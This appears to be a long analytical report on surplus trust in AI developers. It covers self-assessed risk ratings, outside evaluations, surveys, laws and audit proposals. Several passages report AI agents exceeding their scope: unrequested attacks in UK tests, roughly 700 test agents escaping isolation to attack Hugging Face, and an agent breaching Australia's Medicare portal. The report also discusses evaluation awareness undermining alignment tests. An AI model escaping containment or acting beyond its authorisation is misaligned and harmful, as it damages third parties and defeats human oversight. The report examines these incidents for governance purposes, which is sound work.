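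Anthropic argues that the model has not reached CB-2 because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. This is a good argument if Mythos 5.1 was well below the threshold, but a modest improvement matters more if it was close to it. When Anthropic judged Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, it called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic did release Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so people's safety does not depend on the CB-2 judgement alone.

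In its September evaluation, METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, or to assess whether the model was misaligned. Someone who skims the system card might see that outsiders tested the model and wrongly conclude that they confirmed its safety.

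METR did this work unpaid, so unlike the auditors in Gujarat, it had no fee to protect. But it depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. Although this doesn't show that Anthropic weakened anything, readers have to trust METR to have refused any misleading edits.

The "low" rating for Opus 5.5 is worse than the one Anthropic gave two months earlier, though it sounds reassuring. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put the risk from misalignment at "very low". Anthropic had raised this to "low" by 1 September, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after disclosing several incidents involving its models.

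Anthropic carried the rating over from its August Risk Report, which focuses on Mythos 5 and another model it calls Model 2. In one part of that report's argument, Anthropic says its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. If they do, it says, its other precautions are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance that such misalignment exists and the precautions fail is 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 per cent. If the first figure should be 10 per cent, the result is 4 per cent. Since Anthropic claims only moderate confidence in its precautions, the conclusion depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

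Anthropic gives four grounds for that step: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models adversarially, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could weaken the fourth ground, and perhaps the first if earlier models also recognised their tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model might spot a mistake in its developer's reasoning, but its approval adds little to the developer's word, especially when the question is whether such models are trustworthy.

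METR's researchers examined the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say that they relied solely on the company's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer in this position can find a gap in the argument but cannot tell whether the tests went as the company described.

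The system card for Opus 5.5 also contains unflattering results. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. In long conversations it did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations. Readers have more reason to believe these results than the reassuring ones, because Anthropic had little to gain by inventing them.

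### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August, it had said only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI defines the level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

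The announcement came with a reassurance that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, so it was asking the public to believe both that the model was extremely dangerous and that the restrictions made it safe enough to release.

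| Claim about Astra | Who tested | Who judged | Who confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has reached the Critical level | OpenAI | OpenAI | A British government institute found dangerous behaviour but did not rule on the level |
| The restrictions make release acceptable | OpenAI | OpenAI | The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for its published test, so that test could not confirm this |

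The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes OpenAI's warning more believable, but it doesn't show that Astra can break into well-defended real systems.

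OpenAI's admission deserves more weight than its reassurance because a company has more reason to deny a real danger than to admit to one that does not exist. Suppose a developer announces danger in 70 per cent of the models that reach a dangerous level and, by mistake or from caution, in 5 per cent of those that do not. An outsider who starts out thinking a model is as likely to be dangerous as not should raise the chance of danger to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05), or about 0.93, after an announcement. After a denial, she should lower it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.95), or 0.24.

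If the developer is less honest and admits the danger only 40 per cent of the time, an admission still raises the chance of danger to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89, but a denial now leaves it at 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95), or about 0.39. The outsider therefore needs much less confidence in the developer's honesty to believe an admission than to believe a denial.

This works only if admitting the danger has real drawbacks for the developer. Astra's classification had some, since OpenAI restricted a product it wanted to sell and invited closer attention from lawmakers. But it may also have had benefits, because calling a model dangerously good at hacking advertises its ability to customers who want help defending their networks. An early warning can also protect a company from blame later, and OpenAI had an extra reason to be cautious after its agents' attack on another company in July. If such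 motives would lead a developer to announce a danger in 30 per cent of cases where there was none, the first calculation gives 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30), or only 0.70.

An admission of danger is also better evidence of honesty than of competence. OpenAI may sincerely believe that Astra has reached the Critical level and be wrong, because its tests were too easy or its definition too vague. Admitting one danger also doesn't make a company more reliable about everything else. OpenAI had a clear interest in concluding that its restrictions were adequate, so that conclusion needs as much outside checking as Anthropic's assessment of "low".

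### Laws that accept the developer's assessment

Several laws now require developers of advanced models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, to assess the dangers, but they mostly let the developers make the assessment themselves. One reason is that developers know their models best, as Boeing's representatives knew the 737 MAX. Another is that regulators would need to hire many scarce specialists to repeat the tests. Requiring developers to write down their reasoning also gives others something to criticise.

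The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to threaten society on a large scale. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The European Commission's AI Office can supervise developers after release, and the law provides for fines.

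The EU's voluntary Code of Practice contains more detailed instructions. Signatories are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as test models themselves, but there are exceptions, including for a developer that has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, conclude that the EU's rules stop short of requiring third-party involvement. Signatories can use the Code to help show that they comply with the rules, but regulators would presume compliance only if they followed an official technical standard, and none existed for general-purpose models at the end of July 2026.

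California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers have to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to use any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban addresses honesty more directly than competence, because a developer that makes a reasonable, good-faith mistake about its safeguards has not lied about them.

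New York's RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that developers write and publish themselves. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), so as of December 2026 developers' compliance is untested. In both states, a developer that sets an unwise threshold and discloses it honestly may satisfy much of the law, though the disclosure gives critics something specific to challenge.

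### The survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked at how common self-assessment is elsewhere. They examined rules in the European Union and 19 countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, that have influence over AI but no company building the most advanced models. They found 136 provisions on evaluating models or checking claims about them, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party.

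Some rules offer a choice, so the two groups overlap. Even if all 30 third-party provisions also allowed self-assessment, another 60 would still record self-assessment with no independent third party. At least 16 of the 136 record neither, and some of these probably leave the testing to a public authority.

Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. More provisions apply to organisations that use AI systems (43) than to those that supply them (40). The researchers also chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and left out the United States and China. A single detailed document can account for many provisions, as in Australia, where New South Wales supplied 13 of the country's 25. The figures therefore do not mean that two-thirds of the world's AI laws let developers certify their own models.

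Only two binding provisions, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework law on AI, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. Schwab and colleagues also found that most provisions specify a kind of test but not what counts as passing it. A company can comply with such a rule and still choose its own threshold for passing, as Anthropic did with CB-2.

What companies do doesn't always match a rule's legal force. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a voluntary rule in Japan may be stricter in practice than it looks. The survey covers only what the rules require and doesn't measure whether anyone follows them.

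Some governments have set up institutes to test models themselves, so the public depends less on the developer's word. But of the 11 jurisdictions in the survey with such a body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If its staff had concluded that Astra was too dangerous to release, they could have told OpenAI but could not have blocked the release.

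## Whether regulators and the public trust AI developers too much

The UK AI Security Institute cannot block a release, so it must accept a developer's decision whether or not it trusts the developer. A government or the public can therefore depend on developers' safety evaluations without having surplus trust in the developers. Identifying surplus trust requires measuring both how much people trust developers and how much trust developers deserve.

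### How much people say they trust AI companies

Most Americans say they have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, 8 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, and 59 per cent had not too much or none. Both figures were the same in August 2024.

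In a much larger survey published by Anthropic (2026), YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. The share was 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. Anthropic is itself an AI company, but it had little reason to understate trust in itself.

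Two more polls followed in September 2026, after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. They were Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about AI | 15% trust them |
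| Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
| Reuters/Ipsos, Sept 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |

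The September results look worse for the companies, but they don't show that trust fell over the summer, because the questions differ. Someone can distrust OpenAI's chief executive and still trust its engineers.

British figures are a little higher. mr-branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) reposts an Ada Lovelace Institute press release whose headline puts public trust in tech companies at 44 per cent, but "tech companies" includes many firms that build no AI models. In an earlier survey of 3,513 UK residents, over 75 per cent wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety, according to National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would 'boost comfort' with AI*. Opinion may be quite different in Southeast Asia, whose countries Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes as the most optimistic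 about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

A bigger problem is that none of these pollsters asked people whether they believe developers' safety evaluations. Trust depends on the task, and respondents may have been thinking of other tasks. In May, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Big majorities named gaining power and replacing human workers (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). A worker who expects to lose his job because of OpenAI may say he has no trust in its leaders but still believe the numbers in its system cards.

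Some of the trust also seems to depend on politics. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, Republicans rated OpenAI one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios (2026) notes that the White House changed hands in between. If both groups had the same evidence and were judging the same thing, at least one of them would be wrong about OpenAI. But a reputation score covers much more than safety, so the gap only weakly suggests that people judge developers by something other than their record.

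### Using a product without trusting its maker

Confidence in AI companies stayed flat between 2024 and 2026 while use of their products grew. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, though Pew changed the question's wording in between. Twenty per cent use them for medical advice.

Some of these users must distrust the companies. In Pew's survey, 49 per cent of adults used chatbots and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in the companies. Those shares total 108 per cent, so at least 8 per cent of adults were in both groups, and the true overlap is probably much larger. YouGov (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 58 per cent trusted the technology itself little or not at all, so at least 21 per cent had used it despite distrusting it.

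People can use a chatbot while thinking poorly of it without being inconsistent. Under Coleman's rule, the threshold for relying on something is low when the possible loss is small, and someone who asks for a soup recipe risks only one bad dinner. The threshold is higher for medical advice, though a user can reduce the possible loss by checking the answer with a doctor.

Using a chatbot reveals even less about whether someone trusts the developer's judgement of catastrophic risks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would endanger people who had never used it, and one customer closing her account would barely reduce the danger. She can think the company is reckless and still use its chatbot to tidy up her emails, so sales figures are poor evidence that the public accepts developers' safety claims.

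In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day for both work and personal life trusted AI companies more than other people did. They may have assumed that a company with a helpful product is also careful, which would be a mistake, since a chatbot's skill with spreadsheets is no evidence of how well its developer tests for dangerous abilities. But they also trusted every other institution in the survey more, so they may simply be more trusting in general. They wanted government involvement in AI about as much as everyone else, 74 per cent compared with 71. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result from a panel of 1,320 American adults, in which 63 per cent of heavy users and 71 per cent of non-users said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

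### Regulators with little choice

Most laws on advanced AI let the developer assess its own models. A regulator's acceptance of such an assessment is evidence of trust only if the regulator could have refused it. The boiler regulator could refuse, so its acceptance showed that it thought the chance of safety was above its threshold. A regulator without that power accepts the assessment whether it thinks the chance is 0.95 or 0.10, so its acceptance doesn't show what it believes. The pollution regulator in Gujarat kept receiving audits it thought were useless.

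The public bears the same risk whether officials trust a developer too much or doubt it and cannot act, but the remedies differ. Officials who trust it too much need better evidence or more scepticism. Telling the others to be more sceptical would achieve nothing, because they already doubt the developer and instead need staff, access to the models, legal powers or a government that will back them.

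In the United States, political backing seems to be the scarcest of these. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But President Trump backs fast development, and the federal government had taken little action when Reuters published its September poll. Lawmakers who leave safety to the developers may simply want rapid progress or fear losing to China, and may have no view on whether system cards are accurate.

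### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows in unusual detail how officials treat what a developer tells them. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent doing a research task on medical spending got into a government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

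OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found the email about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September, and the government was responsible for those last nine days of delay.

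After reading the email, Services Australia was wary enough to check OpenAI's account itself. Its testers confirmed that the weakness was real, and it took the portal offline. Its staff then searched their own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had left out.

However, the officials could check only because OpenAI had told them where to look. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Australia was still considering a law that would make companies report such incidents. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, told SBS News in *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening". He wanted tougher controls, so he was describing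 reliance without trust, like that of Baier's shop customers.

One document does look a little like surplus trust. On 18 September, while staff were still reviewing the logs, a briefing for the minister described the incident as low impact and said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed patient-level records, personal information, credentials "or data". OpenAI's email had already disclosed that the model read parts of the server's internal program files and settings. If "data" includes those files, the briefing was more reassuring than OpenAI's email. This may have been hasty drafting, and OpenAI has maintained that the agent reached no personal health records.

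The public had to depend on the government as well as OpenAI for information about the breach. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. Australians learned of the breach in late September, when the Prime Minister announced it.

### What escaped from the tests

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old tests, a review it began because of a worse incident. In July, agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Fortune's August account, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source.

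OpenAI also later found that more outside organisations and services had been harmed than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Earlier that month, it had rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Claude Opus 5 as "very low" without having told the public about these break-ins. The break-ins do not refute the rating, because none of them was a catastrophe, but readers needed to know about them to judge it.

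These events are strong evidence about how well developers keep models contained during tests, but much weaker evidence about whether developers measure dangerous abilities correctly. The agents' break-in at a real company confirmed the developer's warning that they are good at hacking.

Even on containment, the record is hard to turn into a number. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If the chance of a break-in were one in ten million per run, containment would hold 99.99999 per cent of the time, but a billion runs would still produce about 100 break-ins. At that rate, someone could rightly trust OpenAI to contain almost any single run but would be badly wrong to trust it to go a year without a break-in. The yearly figure matters more to a government. Real failures also come in clusters, as the 700 agents did, so the number of runs is only a rough guide.

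The total number of victims is also unclear from the 100 that are known. It would be about 123 if OpenAI detected 90 per cent of the organisations its agents had affected and notified 90 per cent of those, but 400 if both figures were 50 per cent.

The same uncertainty applies when a company finds nothing. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes its head of safeguards as saying, "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked." This is better than silence, since a company that reports no incidents may not have searched. But the committee could not repeat the search, so it had to trust Anthropic about both the result and how thorough the search was.

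### A pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose that under its old policy, Anthropic had a 0.90 chance of pausing when its safeguards fell short. Suppose also that under the new policy, it would pause with the same probability when it has a significant lead, which is half the time, and never otherwise. The chance of a pause is now 0.50 × 0.90, or 0.45. Anyone who remembers the old promise and still puts the chance at 0.90 has surplus trust of 0.45 by both measures, since the new policy is public. This would be true even if everyone at Anthropic were as honest and careful as before, because a pause now depends partly on how fast its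 rivals move.

In its defense, Anthropic announced the change openly. On Hawley's account of trustworthiness, a company that withdraws a commitment it no longer expects to keep behaves better than one that leaves the promise in place and breaks it. The announcement was honest, but that does not help people who had supported lighter regulation because of the promise, since Anthropic had always been free to withdraw it.

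The new wording may also understate what Anthropic will do. In August, after the break-ins, the company paused training in some higher-risk environments for several weeks, though no pledge required it to. My invented assumption that it would never pause without a lead would then be too harsh.

### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders who have checked particular claims have tended to support the developers. METR did so on Anthropic's sabotage report, the UK institute on Astra, and Services Australia on the Medicare portal.

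This record is encouraging evidence that developers tell the truth in what they publish. But in each case the developer had supplied the model, the report or the tip, so the record provides little evidence about what developers leave out or fail to notice. Hugging Face was able to notice something OpenAI had missed because it was the victim. A dangerous ability that a developer's tests have missed harms nobody until someone uses it, so there is no victim to report it beforehand.

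Developers also choose which claims outsiders can check. An honest developer might choose the most important claims, but a less honest one might choose those it expects to pass. An outsider who checks three claims and confirms them all has evidence for those three, but should be more cautious about trusting the rest.

### Disclosures, pauses and a withheld model

The developers have also acted against their own commercial interests. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and stopped training its most capable ones again in September, after further incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By October, OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for misbehaviour.

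Kwon also apologised in person. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised the company would now notify those affected immediately. He said that OpenAI had started monitoring models in real time during tests, and that it had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. If OpenAI keeps reporting breaches that quickly, its record will be much better evidence that it can be trusted than the apology.

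The Medicare email is probably the best sign of good faith, because OpenAI might have got away with saying nothing. It is still a mixed sign, because OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the incident, and by then it was contacting other victims, so hiding this one would have been risky.

The pauses are weaker evidence of a commitment to safety if uncommitted developers would also have paused. Suppose that half of developers are committed to safety, and that before any scandal, 60 per cent of committed developers and 10 per cent of the others would shelve a model that failed an internal test. The probability that a developer that shelves one is committed is then 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or about 0.86. After a scandal, with lawmakers and customers watching, perhaps 80 per cent of committed developers and 40 per cent of the others would shelve the model, and the probability falls to about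 0.67. OpenAI's restraint came after the scandal, so it is still evidence in the company's favour, but weaker evidence, like the record of James's monitored workers. The restraint may not last once attention moves on.

The pauses are also evidence that something had gone wrong. A company that stops training because its agents keep escaping shows commitment, but it reveals that it had failed to contain them. Someone who hears only about the pause may trust the company more, when the news should make her trust its containment less. A developer that searches hard for problems and publishes what it finds will look worse, for a while, than one that never searches. People who judge developers by the number of scandals may therefore place surplus trust in those that disclose the least.

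### Who trusts too much

The American public as a whole probably does not trust AI developers too much. Its stated trust is low on every question pollsters have asked, and some people may trust the companies too little on particular matters, such as whether they report test results truthfully. This judgement is fairly secure for the United States, less so for Britain, and little more than a guess for countries where people are more enthusiastic about AI. Some individuals may still trust developers too much. The 8 per cent of American adults who are so confident number about 20 million, and nobody has asked them the reasons for their confidence.

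There is less evidence about regulators, because nobody seems to have surveyed officials about how far they believe developers. Officials' actions fit a lack of power better than too much trust, and Services Australia began checking as soon as it had something to check. Lawmakers have less excuse, since they could have demanded independent testing and mostly chose not to. If they chose self-assessment because they believed developers would do it well, the events of 2026 suggest they had surplus trust, at least in developers' ability to contain models and willingness to report failures promptly. If they chose it to promote growth or compete with other countries, they made a gamble, which is a different mistake from surplus trust but may be just as dangerous.

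The clearest case of surplus trust in the record is the developers' trust in their own test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic ran powerful agents in environments they believed were secure, and the environments failed. The companies were more confident than the environments' actual security warranted. Whether they were also more confident than the evidence justified at the time depends on what their engineers knew before the tests began.

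## Institutional designs that reduce surplus trust in AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic did not learn that their test environments were insecure until agents had broken out of them. An outside inspector might have found the weaknesses earlier. Governments, companies and researchers have suggested many ways to bring outsiders in, from yearly audits to a government licence for each model. In each, outsiders would check some claim that people now accept on the developer's word. The designs differ in which claim they check, how they check it and how they can fail.

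### Yearly audits in Illinois

In the summer of 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Advocates also wanted audits in the California and New York laws, but both states dropped the provision, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

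The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Outsiders don't have to take a developer's word that it has done so, because an auditor reports whether it has "substantially complied", explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor will still want next year's contract, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Illinois did not adopt the remedies that economists tested in Gujarat, which included assigning auditors randomly, paying them from a central fund and randomly re-checking their work.

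The rules on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the act. But it may make her read documents on its premises, restrict her note-taking and forbid copying. An auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to compare what the developer told her in March with what it tells her in October.

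The developer also controls publication. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain its redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The act recognizes that these officials may sometimes hold a full version, but it does not clearly entitle them to one.

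A bigger weakness is that the auditor compares the company's conduct with a framework that the company wrote. A developer that sets a very high threshold for danger can pass easily. The audit also gives developers a reason to promise less. If a framework contains 40 specific promises and the company has an independent 98 per cent chance of keeping each, it has about a 45 per cent chance of keeping them all. Cutting the list to ten raises that chance to 82 per cent without making anyone safer. The act limits this by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover and by making companies publish a justification for material changes, but a company can still cover all ten subjects vaguely.

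The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The bill could still be strong, because a careful company benefits from a rule that binds careless rivals. But companies would also support an audit they expected to pass without changing much.

### California's approved verifiers

California's first step is to establish who is competent to audit AI. Its SB 813 became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law requires a state agency to take steps by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary.

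A companion measure, AB 1405, provides for a state registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, an auditor may not accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if another interest would be likely to impair her objectivity. Audit firms may not punish employees for whistleblowing. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

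With these measures, people don't have to rely on auditors' own claims to be competent and independent. Without some such check, a developer could call any friendly consultancy an independent expert. But developers don't have to hire a verifier, so those with the most to hide can choose not to. In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 1405 as preparation for laws that might require audits, and MLex (2026) expects more rules to follow.

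The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the registry as premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told a committee that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors and that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. She is right about the missing standards, which SB 813's working groups are meant to help identify. But a registry without standards might also lead customers to trust auditors too much, because they may assume that the state has tested the skill of the auditors it registers.

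Auditors also need money and equipment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong, and METR published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI. But few non-profits could afford that much access, and an investigator that relies on getting it free cannot be sure the company will provide it next time.

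### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but it is unclear whether that is the oversight role.

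An external auditor's findings could replace a company's own assurance that its controls work. But under a voluntary accord, a company that dismisses a critical auditor breaks no law. The accord's main value may be that the companies have now made a definite commitment. On Hawley's account of trustworthiness, people have better grounds to complain when a company breaks a commitment than when it fails to do what they only hoped it would do.

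Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported.

Embedded evaluators could check whether a developer has left out anything important, which ordinary audits do badly. A visiting auditor sees mostly what the company shows her. An evaluator who stays for months might notice that the company abandoned a test, or hear an engineer object to a release. Boeing's authorised representatives had this kind of access and noticed problems with MCAS, but they worked for Boeing and their concerns didn't reach the regulator. An embedded evaluator therefore needs another employer, protection against removal and the right to report outside without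 the company's approval, none of which is guaranteed by a pledge to admit evaluators.

Even with all three, an evaluator who works beside the same engineers for a year may come to share their idea of an acceptable risk. Replacing evaluators often would reduce this danger but lose what they had learned. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report does not test the idea, because the reviewers relied only on what Anthropic had written.

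### Certificates and levels of assurance

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent body certify AI products at several levels. The certificate would replace a company's claim to be "responsible", which customers cannot check. The paper draws on economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad discount every seller's claims equally, so a careful company cannot recover the expense of being careful. Publishing more about its product may not help the company, because critics and competitors can use the weaknesses it discloses, while a secretive rival's stay hidden.

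In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27 per cent felt they had the in-house expertise to judge those practices. The sample is small, but the results fit the argument that investors want a signal of responsible practice that they cannot produce themselves.

Under the proposal, certifiers would examine the product in use as well as the model behind it. A company could earn the lowest level with evidence that many responsible firms already produce, such as test results and incident records. Higher levels would require stronger evidence, including that the product benefits people. One precedent is LEED, a rating system for green buildings, which awards four levels and does not demand perfection on any single criterion. Another is SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how firms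 protect customers' data. Suppliers had little choice but to undergo it once business customers began to insist on it.

The comparison with SOC 2 is less encouraging for catastrophic risks. A business that demands a security audit is protecting its own data, but a hospital buying a chatbot has much less reason to pay extra for one that would be less useful to a terrorist, because the victims would probably be other people. Certification therefore seems better suited to faults that would harm the buyers themselves. A single grade that combines safety with benefit could also mislead, because a model might earn a good grade by improving the care of thousands of patients and still be able to help someone make a weapon.

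Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that an industry can capture its certifiers, and they want public-interest governance and regular comparisons between certifiers. They also compared ten existing instruments, from the EU's AI Act to a company's own software tools. None required evidence of benefit, and they rated only one, a Swiss scheme called the Digital Trust Label, as strong on giving the market a usable signal. Because they did the scoring themselves, the comparison is more useful as an overview of the field than as an independent test of their proposal.

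Another approach is to grade the audit instead of the AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed "AI Assurance Levels" that run from time-limited audits to continuous checking meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An early draft of SB 813, by contrast, would have graded AI systems. It had a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

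Grading the audit addresses surplus trust more directly. Suppose 80 per cent of developers follow their frameworks, and those that do pass any audit 95 per cent of the time. A brief audit also passes 60 per cent of the others, while a thorough one passes only 10 per cent. The chance that a developer which passed is following its framework is then

after a brief audit: 0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) = about 0.86

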